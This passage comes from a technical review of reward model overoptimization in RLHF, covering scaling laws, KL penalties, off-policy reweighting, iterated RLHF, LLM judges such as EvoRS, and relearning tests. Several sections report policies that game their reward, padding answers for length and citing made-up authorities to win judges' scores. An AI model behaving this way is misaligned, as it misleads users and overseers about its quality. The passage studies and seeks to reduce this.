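Here $R$ is the gain in gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how fast errors reduce the gains.

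The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gains are gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice as far out, or at four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

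The gains last until $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. (Very close to $d = 0$ the second formula can't be right, since its slope there is infinite.)

The exponential makes the peak for reinforcement learning hard to predict. For illustration, with $\alpha = 1$, the peak lies at about 20 nats if $\beta = 0.4$ and about 41 nats if $\beta = 0.35$. A modest error in the fitted $\beta$ would lead a developer to stop training much too early or much too late.

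Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-*n* does for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

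Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data in a single pass improved results, but making four passes over the same data did not.

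Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that a reward model remains safe to use on larger policies.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers outside the training distribution, where the relation between score and quality changes, as it does above 150 words in the length example. They do so because random noise in the scores can't explain why the curves turn down. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls.

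DPO has no separate reward model to overoptimize, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on length when they extrapolated.

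Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the quickly diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

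Their theory also links the amount of data to a sensible limit on drift. It treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the initial policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use and $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't raise this limit. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by only about $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

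These results don't cover everything that happens in a training run. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of up to 8,192 per prompt, so their policies never moved toward answers that the initial policy hadn't written. Neither their experiments nor Gao and colleagues' main ones used human labels. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the gold reward model and the small ones were all GPT-3-style networks and may have shared errors. A gold reward model also can't reveal cases in which the labelers chose the worse answer.

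### What the KL penalty guarantees

One possible remedy for scores that fail as the policy changes is to penalize its distance from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, although they caution that this may depend on training settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows where the gold score peaks. Ackermann and colleagues likewise found that tuning the penalty's strength improved the gold score of ordinary reinforcement learning.

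The penalty doesn't make the scores more accurate. Tang and colleagues point out that the true and learned objectives contain the same penalty, so subtracting the true objective from the learned one cancels it and leaves the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers. The penalty can only reduce this error indirectly, by keeping the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately.

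How far the policy can move before the scores become unreliable depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose that the reference policy in the length example writes 100 words almost every time, with a score and a true quality of 2, and writes 300 words once in a million answers, with a score of 6 and a true quality of 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.006. But the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of the long answer relative to the short one by $e^{4/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the penalty coefficient. With $\beta = 0.4$, about 2% of answers have 300 words. With $\beta = 0.2$, 99.8% do, and average quality drops from 2 to almost 0. The policy has then moved about 14 nats from the reference, but the resulting penalty of 2.8 points is smaller than the 4-point gain in score.

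A reward model can have a very small error on its training distribution and still produce a very bad policy. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and others subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect mathematically in a simplified model. The inputs are random vectors, the true reward depends on a single hidden direction, and the reward model is a two-layer network that must learn that direction. The paper measures success by the true reward of the resulting policy.

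Offsetting the errors that a lower $\beta$ amplifies can take much more data. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, the part of the error bound that comes from limited data scales as $\beta^{-1.375}\,T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of training samples. Halving $\beta$ would then take about 45 times as many samples to keep this part constant, even if the data cover the new policy as well as before. Because this figure comes from an upper bound, the number of samples actually needed may be smaller. A developer should therefore choose $\beta$ according to how much data the reward model was trained on.

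Scores can also become unreliable when the KL divergence is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above $t$ falls as $1/t^2$, so that one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such an answer once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01 nats.

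This proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training would probably not settle on them. Capping the reward rules them out. The reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, also seemed to have light tails. They found little to exploit even when they deliberately searched for high-scoring nonsense. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the original policy and gained less than 0.03 points of reward.

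Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. The length example violates this assumption, because every word beyond the 150th raises the error and lowers the quality.

### Reweighting the old labels

Labeling new answers from the current policy would be one way to correct the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adapt the reward model as the policy trains, the latter using the policy's internal states. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, by Ackermann and colleagues, instead retrains the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy would be more likely to write.

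The method rests on a standard identity called importance weighting. The expected loss on the new policy's pairs equals a weighted expected loss on the old ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[w\,\ell(\theta)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)},$$

where $\ell$ is the usual reward model loss on one pair. The prompts and the labelers' preferences are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If the new policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5.

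In theory the developer should retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in two or three stages. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with new weights, and then continue training the policy. At each new stage they also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate there. In a toy task where an answer is a point on a plane, three stages brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary reinforcement learning stalled.

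They also prove a bound on the error that remains. Suppose that no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss exceeds $C$. With $N$ labeled pairs and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the reweighted reward model $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model could fit pure noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. With enough pairs, the whole right-hand side approaches zero. Without reweighting, the gap can persist no matter how many pairs there are.

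The difficulty is that the number of pairs has to grow with the square of the largest weight, $W$, to keep the second term constant. Suppose that in the length example, 1% of the original policy's answers were longer than 150 words, and half of the new policy's are. Among 10,000 labeled pairs, about one consists of two long answers. Its weight is $(0.5/0.01)^2 = 2{,}500$, a quarter of the total. If the labeler made a mistake on that pair, the reward model would learn to score long answers incorrectly.

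Weights for real language models can be far more extreme, because small differences in probability multiply across tokens. If each token in two 100-token answers has become 10% more likely, the weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to a small power. In the language experiments this power was 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into about 1.02.

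In the experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the answers. The table gives the share of answers it preferred to the dataset's reference answers. "Standard RL" means reinforcement learning with one frozen reward model.

| Policy | Task | Before RL | DPO | Standard RL | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
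| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B | Chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard reinforcement learning in every case, by 9 to 28 percentage points on summaries and by about 3 on chat. Only the first row averages several runs, so the small differences on chat could be due to chance. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

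It is less clear that reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate comparison on one Pythia model, standard reinforcement learning reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the starting point of the KL penalty reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. Weights as flat as those in the experiments also change the training data very little, and powers up to 0.03 did no better than 0.001. More frequent retraining should help according to the theory, but it gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because an auxiliary network used in training restarts each time. The experiments are good evidence that the procedure works as a whole, but only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

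Large weights also call for caution because they depend on the scores that need correcting. For a policy that is optimal under the KL-penalized objective, the ratio of new to old probability is proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the score from the reward model used to train the policy. Higuchi and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which an imperfect reward model supplies the weights for training its successor. Their error bound contains an extra factor because the weights may concentrate on a narrow set of answers that the first model overrated. Their reward models learn from numerical ratings rather than pairs, so the result applies here only by analogy.

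The method also requires the probability of every labeled answer under the policy that wrote it. A developer who labels answers from a known model can compute this, but many preference datasets mix answers from several models, some of which may no longer be available.

Reweighting also can't supply missing data. In the original length example, no labeled answer has more than 150 words. However the pairs are weighted, the score $L/50$ still fits all of them perfectly, and retraining gives the same reward model, which still gives a 300-word answer a score of 6.

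## Does retraining the reward model on new answers solve the problem?

Retraining the reward model on new answers reduces overoptimization but hasn't eliminated it in experiments so far. In the length example, training on comparisons of longer answers would correct the reward model's scores beyond 150 words, where quality falls. But the policy changes again under the corrected scores, so the developer has to repeat the process. This repetition is called iterated RLHF.

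### One round of iterated RLHF

Round $k$ starts with the policy from the previous round, $\pi_{k-1}$. In the first round this is the model after supervised fine-tuning.

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from $\pi_{k-1}$.
2. Have labelers mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Build a training set from the new pairs and, if desired, pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on this set, starting from the same base network every time.
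5. Decide whether to use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. Decide where the policy starts: from its latest version, from the original model, or from somewhere in between.
7. Train the policy on the chosen reward to get $\pi_k$.

Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily require more labels. A developer can collect 50,000 labels in five rounds of 10,000, although training then has to pause between rounds while the labelers work.

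Anthropic adopted this approach early. While training a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the team wanted more robust and better calibrated reward models, and attributed the models' problems to a lack of data on high-scoring answers.

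Meta's Llama 2 team (2023) likewise trained a series of reward models, collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers before further tuning. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, cite that team's work on how policy drift harms a fixed reward model. They also point out that repeatedly collecting new labels makes the system more complicated and harder to optimize, and that keeping label quality high over a long period takes a lot of work.

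### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested how overoptimization changes over four rounds. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset built for simulating RLHF. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps, and the gold model regularly scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts. Wolf and colleagues ran most settings with eight random seeds and one setting with four.

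The KL penalty was so weak that it hardly restrained the policy. At 0.0001 points per nat, the penalty for a move of 200 nats is only 0.02 points. The gold scores of first-round policies dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats.

With the best settings, the reward model's scores followed the gold scores more closely with each round, and policies reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. For most settings, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds under all settings.

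Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on only the newest preference pairs, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or on every pair collected so far. All three approaches did better than a single round of training and kept gold scores positive even far from the initial policy. Using every pair worked best, particularly at distances of 50 to 200 nats from the initial policy. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest pairs.

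The length example shows why old pairs remain useful. Suppose the policy writes 150 to 250 words after the first round. In every new pair the shorter answer is better, so a reward model trained only on these pairs learns that shorter is always better. If the policy starts again from the original model, this reward pushes it toward answers of 50 words or fewer, whose quality is at most 1. The reward model would learn from the next round of labels that longer is better, and the cycle would start again. A reward model trained on both sets of pairs can learn that quality rises up to 150 words and falls after that.

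In the experiment, reward models trained only on the newest pairs didn't fail this badly. They also provide the best evidence that new answers are valuable in themselves. By the fourth round, the full training set had 4,000 pairs, and its size alone could explain an improvement, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. But the reward model trained on the newest pairs had only 1,000, as many as the first-round model, and still did better than that model. The experiments didn't test collecting all 4,000 labels on the initial policy's answers and training once, so they don't show how much better it is to spread a fixed number of labels over several rounds.

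A developer can also keep the old reward models and combine them with the newest one by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights into a single network. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights was no better overall than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved the results substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooling all the data. These two methods run every reward model on every answer, so by the fourth round scoring takes four times as much computation as using one model.

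Taking the lowest score can work where averaging fails. In the length example, suppose the first reward model gives a score of $L/50$ and the second, trained on longer answers, gives $6 - L/50$. Their average is 3 at every length, so it gives the policy no signal about length. The lower of the two scores equals the true quality. But this depends on the two models sharing a zero point, which preference pairs don't determine. If the second model's scores were all 2 points higher, the lower score would peak at 200 words instead of 150.

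Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies restarted from the original model improved every round with the same method of sampling training pairs. One reason for the difference is that long training makes a policy's answers less varied, so it rarely produces answers that a better reward model could reinforce.

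Another method interpolates between the network weights of the previous starting point and the latest policy, then starts training from the result. This brought steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

Restarting discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds. Ackermann and colleagues got good results without restarting when they reweighted old labels and continued from the latest policy. The results probably differ because of how far the policies had deteriorated. Wolf and colleagues let the first round run well past collapse, and they note that early stopping matters more when the policy doesn't restart from the original model. A developer who stops each round before the policy collapses may be able to keep the progress.

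Average scores can hide some of the remaining errors, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores. They rescaled both models' scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and measured how much the distributions differed. In every round, the distributions grew apart again once the policy had moved far enough, and they did so fastest in the first round. This test can detect errors among the highest scores, which matter most for training. But it doesn't check whether the models agree on individual answers, because two models that rank answers in opposite orders can produce the same distribution.

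A simulation this small can't show how iterated RLHF works with people. The gold model applies the same standard in every round, while human labelers may change their minds, be replaced, or find better answers harder to tell apart. The gold model is also a reward model trained on limited data. When a policy is 200 nats from its starting point, the gold model may be scoring answers unlike any it was trained on, and nothing in the experiment would reveal its mistakes. The experiment also used almost no KL penalty, which makes it a stress test. With a stronger penalty, a developer would probably see less damage in the first round and a smaller benefit from the later ones.

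### How the policy and the reward model shift each other's data

Each reward model shapes the policy that writes the answers for the next reward model. Wolf and colleagues connect this to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the data they have to predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of prompts and answers that results when a policy trains on the reward model with parameters $\phi$. A reward model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

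$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big].$$

Retraining a stable reward model on its own policy's answers would return the same reward model, and the process would be finished.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable point only under strict conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), and a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the data. For example, suppose a reward model starts 1 unit from the stable point and each round of retraining halves the distance. After three rounds, the distance is 0.125 units. If each round instead multiplies the distance by 1.5, retraining moves the model further away, to about 3.4 units after three rounds.

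Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally doesn't meet the condition on the data, because small changes in the reward can cause large changes in the policy. As the formula for the optimal policy implies, this happens most easily when the KL coefficient is small. A stronger KL penalty should therefore make it more likely that the rounds settle down, though it also limits how much each round can improve the policy. (The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex either, so the theorem would not apply directly even with a strong penalty.)

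A stable reward model can still be wrong, because it only has to fit the answers its policy writes. If the policy stopped using a good style in the first round because the reward model underrated it, newly sampled pairs may never include that style, and the mistake can persist. Keeping the old pairs helps somewhat, since they still contain the kinds of answers the policy has stopped writing.

Wolf and colleagues saw no such runaway loop when they pooled the data and restarted the policy. But they ran only four rounds, which is too few to tell whether the process had converged or only slowed down.

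### Using new answers without new labels

Sampling answers costs far less than having people compare them, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model with unlabeled answers. In Reward Learning on Policy, Lang and colleagues first ran ordinary RLHF. They then retrained the reward model on the original human labels and samples from the resulting policy, and trained a new policy from the original fine-tuned model. They tested two ways of using the samples.

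One version changes the reward model's internal representations. It treats two of the policy's answers to the same prompt as two views of the same task, and trains the reward model to represent what they have in common and discard the rest, in order to remove superficial differences. This adds a term to the usual loss on human labels. The new term doesn't require anyone to judge which of the two answers is better.

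The other version creates artificial preference pairs. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a program groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains a big enough share of the answers, the method picks the group's highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random answer from outside the group as the rejected one. Otherwise, it skips the prompt. This assumes that the meaning the policy expresses most often is probably the correct one.

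Both versions slightly improved policies based on LLaMA-7B. The table shows how often judges preferred each policy's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, AI judges | AlpacaFarm, human judges | Vicuna, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 46.8% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Shared representations | 49.1% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| Artificial pairs | 50.2% | 57.4% | 62.5% |

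The differences are all in the same direction, but each one on its own could be due to chance. AlpacaFarm has 805 test prompts and Vicuna has only 80, so the standard error of a single win rate is nearly 2 percentage points on AlpacaFarm and more than 5 on Vicuna.

The artificial pairs also carry over errors from the old reward model, because that model chooses the preferred answer within the largest group. In the length example, nine of ten padded answers to a factual question might have the same meaning, while the tenth contains a mistake. The method would correctly reject the tenth, but it would pick the longest of the other nine as the preferred answer, because the old reward model scores it highest. Training on that choice would push the reward model further toward favoring padding. And for a request such as a poem, the answers may have no common meaning to group them by.

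DIAL, a method Wu and Choudhury proposed in 2025, uses unlabeled text in a different way. It trains a reward model on labeled examples from one domain while pushing the model to represent unlabeled examples from another domain similarly, so that what it learns about preferences in the first domain should carry over to the second. Wu and Choudhury designed it for changes such as a new language, where the standard of quality stays much the same and only the look of the answers changes. Policy drift is harder because the features that distinguish new answers from old ones may be what makes them worse. If the reward model learns to represent 300-word answers like 100-word ones, it may stop rewarding extra length, but it still has no way to learn that the long answers are bad.

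### Updating the reward model during the run

In iterated RLHF, the reward model stays frozen within each round and can become outdated before the round ends. If new labels are cheap, a developer can update it continually instead.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, did this for math problems. Their scorer estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer. A program labels each solution from the policy "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing its final answer with the known one, so every batch provides training data without human labeling. The scorer learns from these labels rather than from preference pairs.

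In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, simply retraining the reward model on each new batch of answers made its accuracy fall quickly toward chance. The policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. The new answers came from the current policy and had accurate labels, so neither outdated data nor bad labels can explain the failure.

Gao, Chen and colleagues attributed it to imbalance. Nearly all solutions to easy problems are correct and nearly all solutions to hard ones are wrong, so a scorer can reduce its loss by learning which problems are easy, without learning to distinguish a good solution from a bad one. They made two corrections, both based on $\mu$, the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are correct.

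The first correction gives each correct solution a weight of $1-\mu$ and each incorrect one a weight of $\mu$. If nine of ten solutions are correct, each of the nine has a weight of 0.1 and the incorrect one has a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 0.9. The second correction adds $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ to the score before converting it into a probability. Ignoring a safety margin in the formula, a score of 0 on this problem now means a 90% chance of being correct, which is the policy's average. The scorer no longer has to learn how hard the problem is, only how solutions to it differ.

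Either correction alone stabilized training, and using both worked best. On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 15.4% with uncorrected updates and 16.7% with both corrections. The policy also received a reward directly from the answer checker, which limited the harm from a poor scorer, but developers working with human preferences have no such checker.

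This failure may be less likely with preference pairs. Each pair contains one chosen and one rejected answer to the same prompt, so the labels are balanced and the prompt's difficulty cancels out of the loss. But pairs can still become uninformative if the policy's answers to a prompt are almost identical, because the labels are then mostly noise. Frequent retraining would fit the reward model to that noise.

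Online updates also helped in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The policy in this paper is a judge that reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. People had written critiques for some of the pairs, and a language model measured how well the judge's main points matched theirs. A separate scorer learned to predict this match and supplied rewards for pairs without a human critique. A frozen scorer became steadily less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, but one that learned from the judge's latest critiques before each training step stayed accurate. The judge trained with the updated scorer performed about as well as one trained with human critiques for every pair. That comparison used familiar data, so the result may not hold for new kinds of tasks.

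Both systems could produce new labels without new human work because their reference material doesn't depend on what the policy writes. Any later solution to a math problem can be compared with the known answer, and any later critique of two fixed answers can be compared with a human critique of the same pair. A preference label only records which of two particular answers is better, so new answers need new labels. This makes continual updating hardest for the open-ended tasks where developers most need learned rewards.

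The extra computation is moderate. In the critique experiment, scoring and updating made each training step 26% longer with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Some of this work ran in parallel.

### Asking a judge directly

Another option is to replace the trained reward model with an LLM judge that scores every new answer. Lee and colleagues at Google described an early form, direct-RLAIF, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. A general language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating becomes the reward. This avoids relying on a reward model that can go out of date as the policy's answers move away from the labeled answers it was trained on. The developer can also change the grading instructions at any time without collecting preference pairs.

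The judge can still make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit. Its weights and instructions normally stay fixed, and people have to write the instructions before seeing how the policy will respond to them. Each score also takes more compute, since judges are usually much larger than trained scorers and may write out their reasoning first.

A judge may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared critiques that accompanied correct verdicts with critiques written by people. It found flaws in 26% of those critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from 2025. In one example, the judge preferred an answer about the French Revolution for its structure, while the human critic preferred the same answer because the other one contained historical errors. A policy trained by this judge could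 learn to improve its structure without correcting its errors. The percentages are probably too high, because a valid point that the human critic hadn't mentioned could count as a flaw.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that fixed instructions become less reliable during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored its answers against a rubric. With a fixed rubric for the whole writing task, the model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 54.9 to 56.3, but the share of answers showing known forms of reward hacking, such as made-up authorities, also rose, from 7.7% to 13.8%.

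A fixed judge can also stop providing useful information. Li and colleagues used fixed rubrics written for each prompt to score answers to writing prompts from before training and after 120 steps. When the judge used a checklist, the share of prompts for which all sampled answers got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. When it rated answers on a continuous scale, that share fell from 50% to 34%. Their training method compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score.

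EvoRS deals with these problems by revising the grading system during training, without changing the judge's weights. Every five steps, a separate language model, GPT-5.4, checks recent answers and their scores for a failure, such as the policy exploiting a criterion, the rubric missing a new kind of flaw, or too many answers getting the same score. It then proposes several changes and tests them on the same answers. A change takes effect only if it fixes the failure without disturbing scores that were already sound.

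The changes can affect how the judge scores as well as what it looks for. In a separate test, Li and colleagues collected 20 answers to writing tasks that cited made-up authorities or used similar tricks. The answers averaged 0.71 when the judge rated them on several criteria, 0.96 when it used a checklist, and 0.42 when it deducted points for flaws. Adding "don't invent sources" to a long list of criteria might therefore barely lower the score, while deducting points specifically for invented sources would lower it more.

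The table compares EvoRS with other ways of using the same judge. The quality scores average the verdicts of three newer AI judges.

| Grading during training | Writing quality | Writing: reward hacking | Roleplay quality | Roleplay: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
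| Criteria added from new answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria drawn from comparing answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

On writing tasks, EvoRS scored only half a point higher in quality than the best fixed rubric, but showed less than half as much reward hacking. Its lead was much larger on roleplay, where every other method left the policy slightly worse than before training.

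Some of this advantage may come from GPT-5.4, a second, proprietary model that EvoRS uses. One of the three models that judged final quality is also a GPT model and may share GPT-5.4's preferences, although EvoRS scored highest with all three judges. No people judged the answers, so the results don't establish that users would notice the improvement.

However, GPT-5.4's help can't explain all of the improvement. Li and colleagues also took the final grading system from an EvoRS run and used it unchanged from the start of a new one. It already contained all of GPT-5.4's corrections, yet roleplay quality reached only 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the system changed during training. When the criteria could change but the scoring method could not, quality reached 61.2. A grading system that suits a policy late in training may therefore work poorly for the same policy at the beginning.

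## Can a reward model trained for one policy train another?

A reward model can train a second policy well when that policy behaves much like the one whose answers the reward model learned from. It may fail with a less similar policy, even if the first policy turned out well. For example, the final EvoRS grading system did poorly on roleplay when Li and colleagues used it from the start of a new run. Researchers had found the same weakness in trained reward models years earlier.

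### The relearning test

The *relearning test* checks for this weakness directly. A researcher freezes the reward model, trains a new policy from scratch on its scores, and sees whether the intended behavior returns. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that a frozen reward model could fail to produce the right behavior in a new agent even though the original agent had behaved well. They gave the test only half a page and didn't study what makes such failures more likely. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

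The original agent's success is weak evidence that its final reward model can train a new agent, because in these systems the agent and the reward model learn together. The original agent trains on a long series of reward models, each corrected with comparisons of its recent behavior. The last one only has to keep an already competent agent performing well. A new agent has to learn everything from that last version, including the early steps that the original agent learned from previous ones.

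McKinney and colleagues argue that if the last version can't do this, the system has learned a policy with the help of a reward but hasn't really learned a reward function. This matters to a developer who wants to reuse the reward model with a different network or a better training algorithm, but not to one who needs only the original policy.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward and loses some for forceful movements. A program labeled pairs of short clips using this true reward, which also let the researchers measure each agent's actual performance. Every run had 50 rounds of labeling and 2,000 comparisons in total, but the amount of training between rounds varied. An agent trained for 1 million steps in total took 20,000 steps per round, and one trained for 8 million took 160,000.

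The original agents performed better with more training, but new agents did worse with frozen reward models from the longer runs. Each amount of training was tested with ten reward models and five new agents per reward model, so a few unlucky runs are unlikely to explain the result.

McKinney and colleagues think the labeled clips are the cause. In an 8-million-step run, the agent soon learned to run well, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. The clips from a 1-million-step run covered poor, middling and good behavior more evenly. A reward model that learned mostly from good running may give poor guidance to a new agent that can't run yet.

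In the length example, suppose the first policy quickly learns to write about 150 words, so that almost every labeled pair compares answers of 130 to 170 words. These labels provide little information about whether a 60-word answer is better than a 50-word one. The first policy never writes such short answers again, so the reward model's errors in scoring them don't harm it, but a new policy that starts at 50 words depends on those scores. McKinney and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it by adding comparisons of poor running to the longer runs.

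### False rewards in unvisited places

A new agent can also find high scores in places that the original agent rarely visited. McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the labeled clips contained little about the outside room. The reward model's scores for the outside room were therefore largely arbitrary, and some cells there scored higher than any cell inside.

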